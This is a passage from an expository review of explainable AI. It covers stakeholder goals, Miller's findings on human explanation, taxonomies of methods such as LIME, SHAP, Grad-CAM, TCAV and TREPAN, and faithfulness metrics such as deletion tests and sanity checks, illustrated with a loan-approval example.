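Trust ranked higher when Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, allowing several answers. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust each came up in 59% of responses, and debugging in 53%. Only 9% mentioned complying with regulations, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had presented as one of two goals common to most audiences.

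Other authors start from the people involved. Langer and colleagues (2021) define stakeholders as those who operate, try to improve, deploy or regulate AI systems, or are affected by their decisions. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review of XAI for the construction industry, they divide each stakeholder's wishes, or desiderata, into two facets. The substantial facet is whether the system has the desired property, and the epistemic facet is whether the stakeholder can know or assess that it does. The loan applicant wants the bank to treat her fairly and wants to be able to tell whether it has. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes a recent shift from broad goals such as fairness towards this approach.

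Langer and colleagues' distinction helps separate the goals that a computer can check from those that can be checked only by observing how people behave. For example, an analyst can compute approval rates for different groups, but has to involve applicants or auditors to find out whether an explanation lets them recognise discrimination. The goals and audiences in the table below come from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but the last two columns do not.

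| Goal | Main audiences | What a computer can check | What only people's behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Domain experts, people affected | How often the model errs, and on which cases | Whether people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |
| Causality | Domain experts, managers, regulators | Which features move the output | Whether explanations lead people to better hypotheses |
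| Transferability | Domain experts, data scientists | Accuracy on data from other places or years | Whether developers can foresee where the model will fail |
| Informativeness | Everyone | Little | Whether people learn something or decide better |
| Confidence | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | Whether results survive small changes to the data | Little |
| Fairness | People affected, regulators | Differences in outcomes between groups | Whether people can spot and contest unfair decisions |
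| Accessibility | Product owners, managers, people affected | Little | Whether non-experts can take part in improving the model |
| Interactivity | Domain experts, people affected | Whether the system responds to a change | Whether users make changes that help |
| Privacy awareness | People affected, regulators | How much personal data leaks out | Whether people notice a risk |

"Confidence" is in the computable column because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the word to mean a model's stability, not how confident a user feels. Causality needs another kind of evidence, because only a study of real borrowers can show whether missing a payment makes people default.

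*Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) similarly classes informativeness, plausibility and satisfaction as matters of human understanding, and faithfulness and robustness as properties of algorithms. It also classes trust as a property of algorithms, which is hard to accept if the aim is warranted trust. A computer can count a model's errors, but whether a loan officer adjusts their trust to reflect those errors depends on the officer.

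Readability does not guarantee the other goals either. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that seeing exactly how a model uses harmless-looking variables is not enough to certify that the model is fair. For instance, someone can read the bank's rule about the age of an applicant's accounts without learning that it mostly excludes recent immigrants.

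### Miller's four conclusions

Miller complains that XAI researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although social scientists have studied the question for decades. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly on how people explain everyday events to each other, and drew four conclusions, each of which affects how researchers should test explanations.

*Explanations are contrastive.* People ask why one thing (the fact, in Miller's terms) happened rather than another (the foil). The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary, or why it refused her now but approved her last year. "You missed a payment" answers the question about the colleague only if he missed none. So a researcher has to specify the foil or ask participants for theirs. Otherwise, participants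 may rate the same explanation differently because they had different questions in mind.

*Explanations are selected.* Miller cites an analysis of a short story about a fatal car accident, which found more than 20 events and 30 causes. People would mention only one or two of the causes. They also favor simple explanations more than they should. In one experiment, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes. Lombrozo later found that people often chose a single cause even when the information given to them made several causes more likely.

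The explanations people prefer may also differ from the ones that help them. Kulesza and colleagues studied a music recommender and found that participants understood it best when explanations were both correct and complete, but these explanations took more effort to use. A test should therefore vary the number of reasons an explanation gives, and measure what participants can do with them as well as which version they like.

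*Explanations are causal.* Under the heading "Probabilities probably don't matter", Miller argues that statistics do not satisfy people unless a cause accompanies them. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students did. Likewise, a loan applicant may learn little from hearing that people with missed payments often default. A researcher could compare that statement with one about how the missed payment changed the applicant's own result. The researcher could also usefully check what kind of cause participants infer, because a feature can change the network's output without affecting whether anyone repays.

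Explanations are social, and people adapt them to what the listener already knows. In one experiment, participants had to explain why a student had assaulted someone at school. Some believed that their partner already knew about the student's character, and others believed that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to supply the information they thought their partner lacked. Researchers should therefore record what participants know beforehand and, ideally, let them ask follow-up questions. Miller also expects people to need fewer explanations as they get used to a system, and to be increasingly distracted by explanations that appear automatically, so testing this takes more than one session.

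Experiments would have to test whether findings about conversations between people apply to credit models. Miller also suggests that when the aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the most likely one. If an experiment measured only whether applicants accepted an explanation, a bank could score well by persuading them of something false.

### Do the definitions already require tests on people?

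Most of the definitions above refer to human understanding. Whether someone understands something is a fact about that person, so researchers who say they have made a model explainable seem to need some evidence about people. *XAI Handbook* (2021) takes this idea furthest. It compares published definitions with those in textbooks and concludes that explanations exist to enable human understanding, and that explanations used only by machines are part of a verification system.

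A few definitions can be met without a person understanding the explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel allow the recipient to be another AI agent. A model meets Rudin's definition if it is useful to someone or if it obeys a constraint from the domain, which a computer can check. Rudin's case for short models does rely on evidence that people can handle only about seven items at once, but this is a general finding, not a test of rule lists.

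Researchers can rely on earlier experiments instead of running their own, as Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for functionally grounded evaluation, but under these definitions someone in the field must have collected the evidence.

Experiments on people also cannot establish everything the definitions require. Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as "an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". Participants can show that an explanation is comprehensible, but they are poor judges of its accuracy because they cannot see inside the model. Nauta and colleagues collect several versions of this objection, including that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations and so penalise methods that correctly report a model's strange reasoning. If the bank's network has learned a nonsensical pattern, a faithful explanation of it will look wrong to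 participants.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also point out that understanding is hard to measure objectively. They then count anything that reduces a model's complexity or simplifies its outputs as XAI. This replaces clarity to a given audience, the property in their definition, with simplicity, which is easier to measure. For this to work, they would need to show that simpler models are clearer to that audience.

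A stronger reply is that much of this research was never meant for lay people. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that explanation techniques are seldom designed with anyone except developers in mind. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), which presents a framework for describing stakeholders and their needs, lists debugging or improving a model as an aim in 21 of 58 works and general understanding of the model as an aim in 16. Auditors may want to detect discrimination, and scientists may want to learn about the data or about neural networks themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues call for more evaluation with people, but they explicitly exempt research on the insides of models when its main goal is scientific.

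This is a good reason not to test a debugging tool on lay volunteers, but the understanding of developers and auditors is no easier to compute than anyone else's. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes explanation as a means to an epistemic end, a change in what somebody believes or understands. The appropriate test is whether explanations help developers to find faults and auditors to detect discrimination.

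The case for not testing explanations on people is strongest in science. Murdoch and colleagues describe how researchers can use a model to suggest relationships, for example between genes, and then confirm them by experiment. If the experiment succeeds, nobody needs to measure how well the biologists understood the model. But that success would be little evidence that the model's explanations help other users. Miller warns that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge whether lay people will find its explanations useful.

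## How do surveys classify explanation methods?

Surveys classify explanation methods by many criteria, but only three are nearly universal: whether a model is inherently interpretable or explained post hoc, whether a method works on any kind of model, and whether an explanation is local or global. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found no other widely shared distinctions. Schwalbe and Finzel list many more because they merged the categories of earlier surveys.

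### The axes

The most practical distinction is often how much access to the model a method needs. A model-agnostic method only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, so the bank could let an outside auditor use one without sharing its network. Model-specific methods also use the model's internals, and many rely on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input or an internal value changes slightly. Schwalbe and Finzel add a hybrid category for methods such as DeepRED, which extracts rules from a neural network and needs the network's intermediate outputs but not its full architecture.

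The line between local and global explanations is not sharp. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, a local explanation can cover a group of similar cases, and researchers can combine local explanations into a global one. For example, a method called SpRAy groups similar heatmaps (pictures that highlight the influential parts of an image) for many outputs, which can reveal patterns in the model's overall behaviour.

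Two options fall between building a readable model and explaining a finished one. A blended model joins a readable part to an unreadable one, for example by imposing logical rules on a neural network's outputs. A self-explaining model produces an explanation along with each output. For instance, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) trained a second network alongside an image classifier to write a sentence justifying each classification. That sentence is also the output of a trained network, so somebody still has to check that it is faithful.

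Methods also differ in what they explain. Like Gilpin and colleagues, Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish a model's processing from its inner representation. They add the model's development during training, its uncertainty, and the data. Most methods explain processing, as the bank's feature scores do. A method called influence functions would instead estimate which past loans most affected the network during training. Surveys cover explanations of data less often, and Paterakis and colleagues name only four earlier surveys that cover them.

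The output may be feature scores, a counterfactual, rules, typical examples, a plot or a graph. Schwalbe and Finzel separate the output from its presentation, since the bank could give the same feature scores as a bar chart, a table or a spoken sentence. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, a 2021 survey by Vilone and Longo, classifies methods first by presentation, as numerical, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed, and only then considers access to the model.

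Interactivity is whether users can do more than read the explanation. Some systems let them explore alternatives, and others accept corrections. EluciDebug, for example, lets users change how much weight a feature gets.

### Schwalbe and Finzel's procedure

Schwalbe and Finzel arrange the axes in the order in which someone might build an explanation system.

1. Define the problem. The bank's task is classification, its data are tabular, and its model is a neural network that nobody can read, so it needs a post-hoc method unless it replaces the network.
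2. Choose the explanation method. Schwalbe and Finzel treat this as a function with inputs, outputs, a degree of interactivity and mathematical constraints. Access and the local or global distinction come under inputs. One possible constraint is a limit on how often the method may query the model, which an owner might impose to stop people from searching for inputs that trick it.
3. Choose the metrics, which they group by Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

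They also write that the designer should first work out what the particular use requires, but they leave the analysis of uses, including the recipient's background, out of their survey. The bank could therefore use their scheme to describe its options, but not to find out whether a rejected applicant needs feature scores or a counterfactual.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. It works like this:

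1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. For the loan applicant, the parts could be her income, debts and so on.
2. Make several thousand variants by switching off parts at random. Switching off a word deletes it. Switching off her income could mean replacing it with a typical income.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
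5. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

The last step is to find the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the variants, where f is the black box and π(z) is the weight of variant z. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. With 5,000 variants, explaining an output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

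In one example, a classifier sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one of its outputs depended on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection, which would not help it classify messages from elsewhere.

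The choice of parts limits what LIME can reveal. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, the label doesn't depend on any single patch, so switching patches off cannot explain it. The linear model may also fit badly even close to the original case, though the analyst can measure the fit on the variants and report it.

### Shapley values: dividing up a change

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given case and the base value, which is the output expected when no feature is known. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

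Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt. Its output is 0.5 with neither known, 0.3 with income known, 0.4 with debt known and 0.1 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.20 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.30 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The two attributions sum to −0.40, the change in output from 0.5 to 0.1. Income lowers the output by 0.20 if it is revealed first, and debt lowers it by 0.10 if it is revealed first. The remaining drop of 0.10 occurs only when both are known, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. An applicant who sees only the final scores cannot tell that part of her result came from the combination of income and debt.

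For n features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 15 features there are 32,768 possible sets, so SHAP usually approximates the values.

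Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the change in output. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. This result depends on first deciding what it means for a feature to be "unknown". A common shortcut assumes that the features are independent and fills in unknown ones from other people's records. If income and debt are related, this can mean running the network on very unlikely applicants.

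SHAP and LIME are closely related because both express an output as a sum of feature effects. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make LIME's regression return Shapley values. In the two-feature example, the regression has to match 0.5 and 0.1 exactly and fit 0.3 and 0.4 as closely as it can. The best-fitting effects are again −0.25 and −0.15, which give 0.25 and 0.35 instead of 0.3 and 0.4.

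### Grad-CAM: a heatmap from inside the network

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain convolutional neural networks, which process images with filters that respond to visual patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. To show which parts of a picture count towards the label "tiger cat", Grad-CAM takes these steps:

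1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the "tiger cat" score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients within each map to get that map's weight.
4. In each cell, multiply the maps by their weights and add the results. Replace negative totals with zero, since they probably belong to other labels.
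5. Stretch the grid over the picture as a heatmap.

The weight of map k is αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ, where y is the score, Aₖ is the map's value in a cell and the sum runs over its Z cells. The heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ). If two maps have weights 0.6 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 3 and 4 gets 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, which becomes zero.

This takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Covering one patch of the picture at a time gives very similar heatmaps but needs far more computing. The grid is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in some networks, so it can locate the cat without showing why the network labelled it a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the heatmap by a finer one from another method, which brings out the stripes and pointed ears.

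### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by reversing the usual training procedure. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model. Their search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, looking for the changed application x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the network, y′ is the target output, such as the bank's cut-off, and d is the distance between the real application x and the changed one. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises changing the application. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. A single search can get stuck, so the method starts from several random points. The different end points can serve as a set of counterfactuals.

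The distance d is the sum of the changes to all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary on it. Suppose this deviation is £10,000 for income and 12 months for the time since the last missed payment. Raising the applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000 adds 1.5 to d. Moving her missed payment from 8 months ago to 14 months ago adds 0.5. If either change would get her the loan, the search returns the second. This distance also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

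Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals for a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals changed the race of black students, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that a prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

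### Concept vectors: testing an idea the user chooses

Scores for single pixels mean little to most people. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure the influence of a concept instead, such as stripes in recognising zebras. Their method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes, and random pictures for comparison. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept.
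2. Run both sets through the network and record its internal values, or activations, at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, compute whether moving its activations slightly in that direction raises the "zebra" score.
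5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it does.

The quantity in the fourth step is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a) · v, where a is the activations for picture x, h is the part of the network that turns them into the "zebra" score, and v is the concept vector. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. A tiny positive effect raises the TCAV score as much as a large one.

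Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. So Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Users should also check what their pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first.

### Rule extraction: a tree that imitates the network

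TREPAN is about two decades older than the other methods described here. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed it to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that imitates a neural network:

1. Label the training cases with the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes.
2. Find the branch where another question could help most. TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 30% of cases and 20% disagreement scores 0.06, ahead of one with 5% of cases and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025.
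3. Generate artificial cases that would reach this branch and run the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 to work with.
4. Add the question that best separates the network's outputs. It may combine conditions, for example "Are at least two of these true: no missed payment, low card debt, accounts over four years old?"
5. Stop extending a branch when nearly all its cases have the same output, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

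The artificial cases give TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree-building, which has fewer real cases to work with further down the tree. On heart disease data, accuracy was 84.5% for the networks, 81.8% for TREPAN's trees, and 71.0% for trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases.

### The six methods on the axes

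All six methods are post-hoc. None accepts corrections from the recipient, though TCAV users choose which concept to test. The table below shows the other axes. It largely follows Schwalbe and Finzel, who classify every method here except the counterfactual search.

| Method | Access needed | Scope | What it explains | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Local | Processing | Feature scores |
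| SHAP | Outputs only, in its general form | Local | Processing | Feature scores |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | Local | Processing | Heatmap |
| Counterfactual search | Gradients, in the version by Wachter and colleagues | Local | Processing | A changed input |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Global, for one label | Inner representation | A score for each concept |
| TREPAN | Outputs only | Global | Processing | Decision tree |

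TCAV's classification is the most debatable because its concept vector describes the network's internal representation, while its score describes processing, by measuring how the concept affects the output.

### Where the classifications disagree

Speith divides the eleven papers into four groups. Samek and Müller (2019) classify methods mainly by how they work, for example by altering inputs or by using the model's structure. McDermid and colleagues (2021) classify them by what they produce, which can be feature scores, examples, or surrogates (simpler models that stand in for the original). Five papers classify methods along several independent axes. The remaining four, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey, first sort methods by whether they are post-hoc and whether they work on any model, then by whether they explain through simplification, feature relevance, visualization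 or local explanation.

Those last four categories overlap. LIME belongs in all of them because it fits a simplified model, gives feature scores, can display them as a picture and explains one case. Two of the four papers also exclude visual and local explanations from their model-specific methods, although Grad-CAM is visual, local and model-specific. Speith calls parts of this mixed approach "highly misleading", which is hard to reconcile with considering it the best one for newcomers.

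Even surveys with similar categories can classify the same method differently. McDermid and colleagues classify integrated gradients, which produces feature scores for neural networks, as gradient-based, but Samek and Müller list it among the methods that alter the input. Both descriptions are true because the method averages gradients along a path from one input to another. The two surveys also disagree about DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. McDermid and colleagues list it among the methods that alter the input, but Samek and Müller do not.

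Other disagreements arise because surveys classify methods by different properties. Belle and Papantonis (2021) classify counterfactuals by scope, as local explanations, while McDermid and colleagues classify them by output, as examples. Schwalbe and Finzel list SHAP as visual, while Vilone and Longo list it as numerical, presumably because people often plot its numbers.

Schwalbe and Finzel are not always consistent either. They describe partial dependence plots, which show how a feature affects the model's average output, as global, and individual conditional expectation plots as the local equivalent. But in their summary table, they mark individual conditional expectation plots as global and don't mark partial dependence plots as global.

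Speith proposes classifying methods on independent axes, including one for how a method works and one for its result, and allowing several answers on each. This would resolve most of the conflicts, because LIME could be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. It would also make the scheme longer, with no obvious limit on the number of axes. Sokol and Flach already list more than 30 properties on which methods can differ.

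### What the seven main criteria leave out

Schwalbe and Finzel summarise their example methods using the seven criteria they call the most significant in the literature. These are the model's task, the form of interpretability (such as post-hoc or built in), whether the method is model-agnostic, whether it is local or global, what it explains, how it presents the explanation, and the type of explanation. The first two come from the problem definition in their procedure and the other five from the explanation method. None comes from the metrics or records whether people understood the explanation.

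Surveys have some reason to leave out how well people understand an explanation, since that depends on the person and the task, while whether a method is local does not. But their tables could still record whether anyone had tested each method, on whom and with what result.

The papers that introduced LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and TCAV all report experiments with people. In the TCAV paper, however, Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge the pixel-based heatmaps they were comparing with TCAV, not TCAV's own explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts using LIME could tell which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps helped untrained users recognise the stronger of two networks, even when both made the same predictions.

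Craven and Shavlik considered a decision tree's comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they counted its questions and symbols. From these counts they argued that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees. Schwalbe and Finzel's table has complete entries for both LIME and TREPAN, but a reader choosing between them would not learn from it that only LIME had been tested on people.

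## How do surveys say an explanation should be measured?

Researchers have proposed several hundred measures of an explanation's quality. Many are calculations that involve no participants, such as Craven and Shavlik's count of the questions in a decision tree. Surveys of evaluation sort these measures by the property each is meant to assess. Nauta and colleagues provide one of the most extensive schemes.

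### Twelve properties of a good explanation

Nauta and colleagues object to treating explainability as something a model either has or lacks. They collected the properties that conceptual papers want from an explanation, merged those that overlapped, and arrived at 12, all with names beginning in "Co". Six of these Co-12 properties concern an explanation's content, three its presentation and three its user. For the refused loan applicant, they raise these questions:

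| Group | Property | Question in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Did the missed payment affect the network's output as much as the explanation indicates? |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the network's behaviour does the explanation cover? |
| Content | Consistency | Would the same application get the same explanation again? |
| Content | Continuity | Would a nearly identical application get a similar explanation? |
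| Content | Contrastivity | Does it show why the bank refused her rather than approving her? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Does it use ideas she knows, such as income? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How many features or rules does she have to read? |
| Presentation | Composition | Is the format clear? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does it show how certain the network is, or how certain the explanation is? |
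| User | Context | Does it suit her needs and knowledge? |
| User | Coherence | Does it fit what she, or an expert on lending, already believes? |
| User | Controllability | Can she correct it or explore it further? |

Some of these properties conflict. A more complete explanation is usually less compact, and a correct explanation of a badly trained network may not be coherent. Nauta and colleagues do not expect any method to do well on all 12, and they accept any trade-off that the method's designers can justify.

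They also match 29 computed tests to the properties, with at least one for each. Six tests are mainly about correctness and four about completeness, while composition, confidence and controllability have one each.

### Measures at the three levels

Schwalbe and Finzel sort measures by how much they involve people, using Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels:

- Functionally grounded, with 11 measures: faithfulness, localisation accuracy (whether the explanation marks the right places, when someone knows which those are), completeness (the range of inputs for which it holds), overlap between rules, a surrogate's accuracy on the original task, the explanation's size, the computing it requires, stability, consistency, sensitivity, and expressiveness (how much detail its language allows).
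- Human-grounded, with five: interpretability, effectiveness, the time people need to form a working idea of the model, how much they understand at a given point in an interactive explanation, and how much information they feel they have received.
- Application-grounded, with six: satisfaction, persuasiveness, better judgement about when to trust the model, better results from the person and the model together, how much manual work the system saves, and how new the information is to the user.

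In this scheme, interpretability is how well a person's mental picture matches the explanation, and effectiveness is how well that picture matches the model itself. The applicant could memorize the rule list that imitates the bank's network and still wrongly expect a refusal on £45,000, in which case she would do well on interpretability but badly on effectiveness.

The boundary between the last two levels is less clear. A researcher could ask either lay volunteers or loan officers how satisfied they are, so the level depends more on the participants and the task than on the measure. Persuasiveness is not always desirable, since a persuasive explanation can lead a loan officer to accept the network's mistakes. Schwalbe and Finzel define each measure in a few sentences and refer readers elsewhere for ways to calculate it.

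### Deletion and insertion

To test whether feature scores are faithful, a researcher can remove the features with the highest scores and see how the model's output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced widely used versions of this test for images. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Run the model on the full input and record its output for the label it chose.
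3. Replace the top feature with a neutral value and run the model again.
4. Continue down the ranking until no features are left.
5. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly and the area should be small.

Suppose the bank's network gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 for the applicant. Explanation A ranks her missed payment first, then her income, then the length of her credit history. Explanation B ranks the same features in the opposite order. The figures are invented:

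| Features removed | Output, A's order | Output, B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 |

We get the area by averaging each pair of neighbouring outputs and then averaging the results. This gives (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.37 for A and (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.60 for B. A's area is smaller, so A scores as more faithful.

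The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the most important ones first, so a larger area is better. Because B's order is the reverse of A's, each one's insertion outputs are the other's column read from the bottom up. A's outputs are 0.10, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, with an area of 0.60, while B's area is 0.37. With more features the two tests can disagree, because deletion checks whether the top features are necessary for the model's output and insertion checks whether they are sufficient.

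An area of 0.37 means little without a comparison. If a model relies about equally on 100 features, its output will fall slowly even when the ranking is perfect. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the curve with one for a random order, as does *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such scores.

### How the scores can mislead

As with Shapley values, the researcher has to replace a removed feature with something, and the resulting application may be unlike any in the training data, such as one from someone with no income who makes large monthly repayments. The network's output may then change because the application is strange, regardless of how important income really is.

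Petsiuk and colleagues noticed this problem with images. If the first pixels restored to a plain background happen to form an oval, the model may classify the image as a balloon, so they started the insertion test from a blurred picture. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The choice of replacement can determine which method ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 feature attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image network. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on whether the replacement was, for example, black, an average colour, random noise or shuffled pixels.

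They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies one feature by 2 and another by 1, and their values are 1 and 5. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second looks more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output twice as much for the first, so the first looks more important.

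Rankings by insertion were steadier across 11 replacements, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. A method could therefore score well by quickly restoring a recognisable picture. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images natural, so they designed a model-specific replacement that improves this trade-off.

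Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that a map can get a top insertion score without reflecting how the model made its original prediction. They built maps purely to maximise the score, then switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, one at a time, until the prediction's probability fell below half its starting value. With those channels off, the maps kept about 80% of their insertion score. The restored pixels were producing the right label through parts of the network that the original prediction had not depended on. Zhang and McMillan conclude that an explanation must affect the output to be faithful, but that this is not enough.

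Correlated features cause a different error. Suppose the application also lists late fees, which give the network the same information as the missed payment. If an explanation ranks the missed payment first, income second and late fees last, the outputs might be 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.10. The area is 0.70, worse than B's, although the network uses the missed payment. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) list correlated features as a known failure of the deletion test. They also warn that a method could score well just by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural.

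Nauta and colleagues describe several attempted solutions, all with drawbacks. Researchers can retrain the model on inputs with features missing, but then they are testing a different model. They can also use a second, generative model to fill the gaps realistically, but the shape of the removed area can still reveal what was there.

### Randomising the model

A simpler check is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's parameters with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. A heatmap that stays the same cannot describe what the network learned.

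Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail from guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM, also failed, so its sharper heatmaps were less trustworthy than Grad-CAM's.

Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. Someone looking only at the outline could have missed the change.

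In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels had no real connection to the images, so this network's explanations should differ from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

An explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong, because it can change when the model changes and be incorrect both times. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects and trained one model to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting the object that determined the label. The result therefore depends partly on the images and the task.

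Researchers can test an explanation's correctness more directly when they know how the model reasons. They can explain a readable model as if it were a black box, or create data with only one useful clue. Nauta and colleagues give the example of artificial flowers whose classes differ only in the colour of one part, so a correct explanation should highlight that part. Researchers first have to check that the model classifies the flowers almost perfectly, because otherwise it may not have learned the intended clue.

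### Fidelity, stability and size

The usual test for a surrogate such as the bank's rule list is fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model. Comparing the two models' accuracy is a poor substitute. The network and the rules could each be right about 800 of 1,000 applications but agree on only 600, if they are wrong about different ones.

Nauta and colleagues share Rudin's concern that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasoning. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, it is possible to construct another with identical outputs on the data but completely different explanation heatmaps. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, so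 high fidelity was a poor guide to correctness.

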